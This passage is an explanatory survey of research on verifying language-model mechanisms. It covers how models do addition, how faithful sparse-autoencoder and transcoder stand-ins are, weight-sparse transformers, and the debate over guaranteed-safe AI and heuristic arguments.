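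These accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 counts as a heuristic in one account, a point on a circle in another, and part of the last-digit path in a third. The clusters at layer 18 suggest at least some of the heuristics combine in an orderly way, though Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as only part of a more complicated mechanism.

### Why none of them covers every sum

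Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three language models on addition with all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. This checks exhaustively whether a model gives the correct sum for every pair, and none of the three did. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%, which leaves about 200 wrong sums for the best of the three. No method can therefore prove that any of these models adds correctly on all of these inputs.

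A model that makes mistakes can still have a fully verified mechanism, as long as the description also predicts the mistakes, but none of these accounts does. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more relevant heuristics, but those heuristics gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This difference in averages would not predict which sums will fail.

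The interventions also covered far fewer cases than the accuracy check:

| Account | Main test | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | 100 prompts per operation to find the circuit and 100 to evaluate it, all answered correctly | About 9% of the most important neurons, and which prompts fail |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Swaps averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, all answered correctly | How the helices for the two numbers become the helix for the sum |
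| Feucht and colleagues | Swaps and ablations, mainly at layer 18 | Probably some neurons with long periods, and how a sum such as 14 becomes February |

Using only correct answers makes sense for finding out how a model succeeds, but it removes the cases that matter most for verification.

Faithfulness scores can mislead too. Nikankin and colleagues report that their circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96 and accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but this doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of sums right. They calculate faithfulness by dividing the logit of the right answer by the highest logit, then rescaling the result so that a fully ablated model scores 0. If the right answer has a logit of 24 and a wrong one has 25, the ratio before rescaling is 0.96, even though the circuit gives the wrong answer.

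The main obstacle here is the lack of an exact step to test. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities such as $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$, but they could not isolate that computation. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. With 10,000 sums there are 100 million ordered pairs for an interchange test, and at a thousand runs a second, testing one component on all of them would take a little over a day. Even a complete test would apply to only one wording of the question. Kantamneni and Tegmark got much better results from prompts that included instructions than from the bare sum, so the wording has to be part of the declared domain.

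### Explaining a stand-in

Anthropic's account raises a further problem because the researchers found the two paths in a replacement network rather than directly in Claude's neurons. A replacement network is trained to imitate parts of the model with features that are easier to label. Two types are common. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the residual stream at some layer from a small number of active features, chosen from many thousands. A transcoder also uses a small number of active features, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. The crosscoders in the work on compact proofs are closely related.

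An explanation based on these features describes the stand-in, and it applies to the model only as far as the two agree. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested how well they agree on a known task. Goodfire trained a stand-in for the MLPs of GPT-2 small, with 589,824 features in all, and its best version had a token accuracy of 59%. The task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had found in 2023 that certain neurons in GPT-2 small promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

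The stand-in also had features that respond to larger numbers, but some behaved differently from those neurons. One promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would support 62 as an ending even when that year was 1790. Goodfire suggests that such a feature may look odd only because the analysis isolates it from the others. The odd behavior could also mean that the stand-in solves the task differently from GPT-2.

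When researchers replace an MLP with a stand-in, they can force agreement with the original model on a single prompt by adding back the stand-in's error. If the MLP outputs 5.0 and the stand-in outputs 4.2, they add 0.8. The patched network then gives exactly the model's answer, but the 0.8 remains unexplained, and the correction might be −0.9 on another prompt. A claim about every input would need a bound on these corrections.

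### How large is the gap?

Ladner and Althoff set out to prove such limits. They first tested whether the features stay the same when a sentence is reworded but keeps its meaning. They chose one word in each sentence and recorded the model's internal vectors at that word across several paraphrases. They made minor paraphrases by replacing one earlier word with a synonym, and major ones by having a language model rewrite the sentence. They then found the smallest box containing those vectors and searched it for the point that displaced as many of the 20 strongest features as possible.

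The table shows roughly how many of the 20 features were left at the worst layer, converted from the overlap index that they report.

| Model | Stand-in | Minor paraphrases | Major paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 16 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 15 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 13 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 14 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 13 | 7 |
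| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 14 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 14 | 7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 11 | 4 |

This is a harsher test than paraphrasing alone, since most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence. Ladner and Althoff's main illustration has the same weakness. In a request about how someone could "culture a sample", four of the eight strongest features concern biology, and they describe how a synonym attack, with "somebody" for "someone", removes all four. But the features disappear at a point the search found inside the box, and the example doesn't show that they disappear when a user types "somebody".

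When a paraphrase changes the stand-in's features, the model itself may also be responding differently. GPT-2's predicted next token changed for 21% of the minor paraphrases. A stand-in with stable features may still be a poor one, since one that always showed the same features would pass a stability test perfectly.

Ladner and Althoff therefore measure the gap between stand-in and model directly. For a transcoder at layer $k$, they look for the smallest $\delta$ they can certify such that

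$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_k(h) - \mathrm{TC}_k(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the box}$$

The double bars mean the largest difference in any single coordinate. For an autoencoder, they compare its output with the original vector. A verifier propagates the whole box through the MLP and the stand-in together and computes an upper bound on how far apart their outputs can be. Searching for points where the outputs differ most gives a lower bound, so the true worst case lies between the two.

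For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the certified gap was typically below 1, which is about as much as the model's own vectors changed between adversarial inputs. The gap grew in later layers. The verifier's conservative bounds don't fully explain this growth, because the differences found by the search grew as well. Ladner and Althoff say that the autoencoders at later layers are arguably too unfaithful to interpret.

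Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors cut the certified gap by about 90% and the number of active features on an ordinary input from 74 to 14. The median certified gap was still around 50 per coordinate, for boxes that typically extended 0.69 in each direction. The benefit also depends on the size of the box. When every box extended 0.1 in each direction, this kind of training cut the median gap from 320 to 95, but at 0.01 it raised the median from 11 to 30. Of the 20 strongest features, only two or three could be guaranteed to stay in the top 20.

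Each certificate covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff propose to connect the certificates by showing that every possible output of one block falls inside the box assumed for the next. At layer 6, their boxes are about five times too small for this. Enlarging them loosens the bounds, and the errors then compound from layer to layer, as in the compact proofs. Each box also covers only the paraphrases used to build it. A stand-in can also match the model closely yet lack a separate feature for something dangerous, so an auditor reading the feature labels would miss it.

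### Making the model itself sparse

Another approach is to train a language model that can be studied without a stand-in. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced almost all of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything that a given task didn't need. For simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, the remaining circuit was small enough to follow by hand. These circuits were around sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted equally well overall.

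This removes one source of doubt, because the circuit consists of the model's own weights. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by ablation but did not prove anything about every input. A circuit of this size is a natural candidate for an exact check like the one on Somani's three-edge quotation circuit, without anyone first installing a program in it.

Sparser weights make a model less capable for its size, and Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable ordinary one. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also report early attempts to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. That might avoid much of the extra compute, but researchers would again have to ask how closely the two models match.

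### Is full verification a sensible goal?

The methods so far assume a specification of the right output, but nobody can write one for most of what language models do. A request to summarise a letter has many good answers, and no formula separates them from the bad ones. Partial specifications have the same problem. The rule "Mention nobody who isn't in the letter" is ambiguous when the summary says "the landlord" and the letter gives only a name.

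Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue for guarantees anyway in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), though not for a proof about every weight. They want three things: a model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to that model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. They argue for this partly because tests and interpretability studies cover only the situations that somebody has tried, and a highly capable system may cause a disaster in a situation that nobody tested.

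The proposal also avoids some of the problems with opaque networks. Nobody has to understand the AI itself if it must submit a plan or a program along with a proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

Dickson argues the opposing case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof concerns a model of the world, and he does not expect adequate models for the most serious threats any time soon. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a far more detailed model of human biology than any that exists, and data that nobody has collected. He doubts that more capable AI will soon remove this obstacle, because better theorem proving would not supply the missing knowledge of the physical world.

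The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model, and Dickson does not dispute that formal verification works for software with a clear specification. They disagree about how much of the danger from AI arises in situations where people can write good models and specifications. People can probably write them for a chip design or a machine's control program, but probably not for a conversation with a stranger.

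Addition shows why narrow guarantees are attractive and how they are limited. A calculator is easy to verify, so a language model could pass its sums to one. Bie and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and it usually calculated the answer with a short Python script. It was much more accurate than the other models but still made mistakes, because it either didn't run a script or copied the result wrongly. Ordinary software could ensure that the calculation is run and the result copied correctly for any question written as two numbers and a plus sign. If the sum is hidden in a story about apples, the system must first recognise that a sum is required, and that step has no complete specification. Quirke and colleagues had a related difficulty when further training changed the addition weights they had inserted into a larger network.

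A narrow property can be proved only if the model satisfies it. It would be useful to certify that a model's prediction stays the same when one word is replaced with a synonym, but GPT-2's prediction changes about a fifth of the time, so a perfect verifier would return counterexamples. The model would have to be retrained first, much as Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder.

### Estimates in place of proofs

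The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, is looking for something between a proof and a test, which *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls a heuristic argument. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of a system, treating parts of the system as independent until somebody points out a connection. Unlike a proof, it can be wrong, and a further argument can revise it.

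Suppose 1,000 small errors inside a network each add or subtract 0.01 from the lead of the right answer, and the lead is 1. In the worst case, the errors all point the same way and total 10, so a proof that uses only their number and size fails. If the errors are independent, their total is typically about 0.3, and it cancels the lead on roughly one input in 1,300. This estimate is far more informative than the worst-case bound, which rules nothing out, but it gives a failure rate and does not prove that the network never fails.

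The assumption that errors are independent is least reliable on unusual inputs, where a verifier most needs it. Errors that are unrelated on ordinary sums might all be correlated during a carry cascade, because the same unusual digits cause them. Someone who knows about cascades can account for this correlation and get a better estimate, but the estimate then depends on someone having thought of cascades, just as a list of edge cases depends on someone having thought of each case.

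Wu and Hilton's recombination method for rare outputs, also from this programme, makes an assumption of this kind and tends to overestimate because the assumption is not quite true. They tried it on networks of at most four layers. For a model the size of GPT-J, such an estimate would also need to account for how the parts depend on each other, and for addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers.
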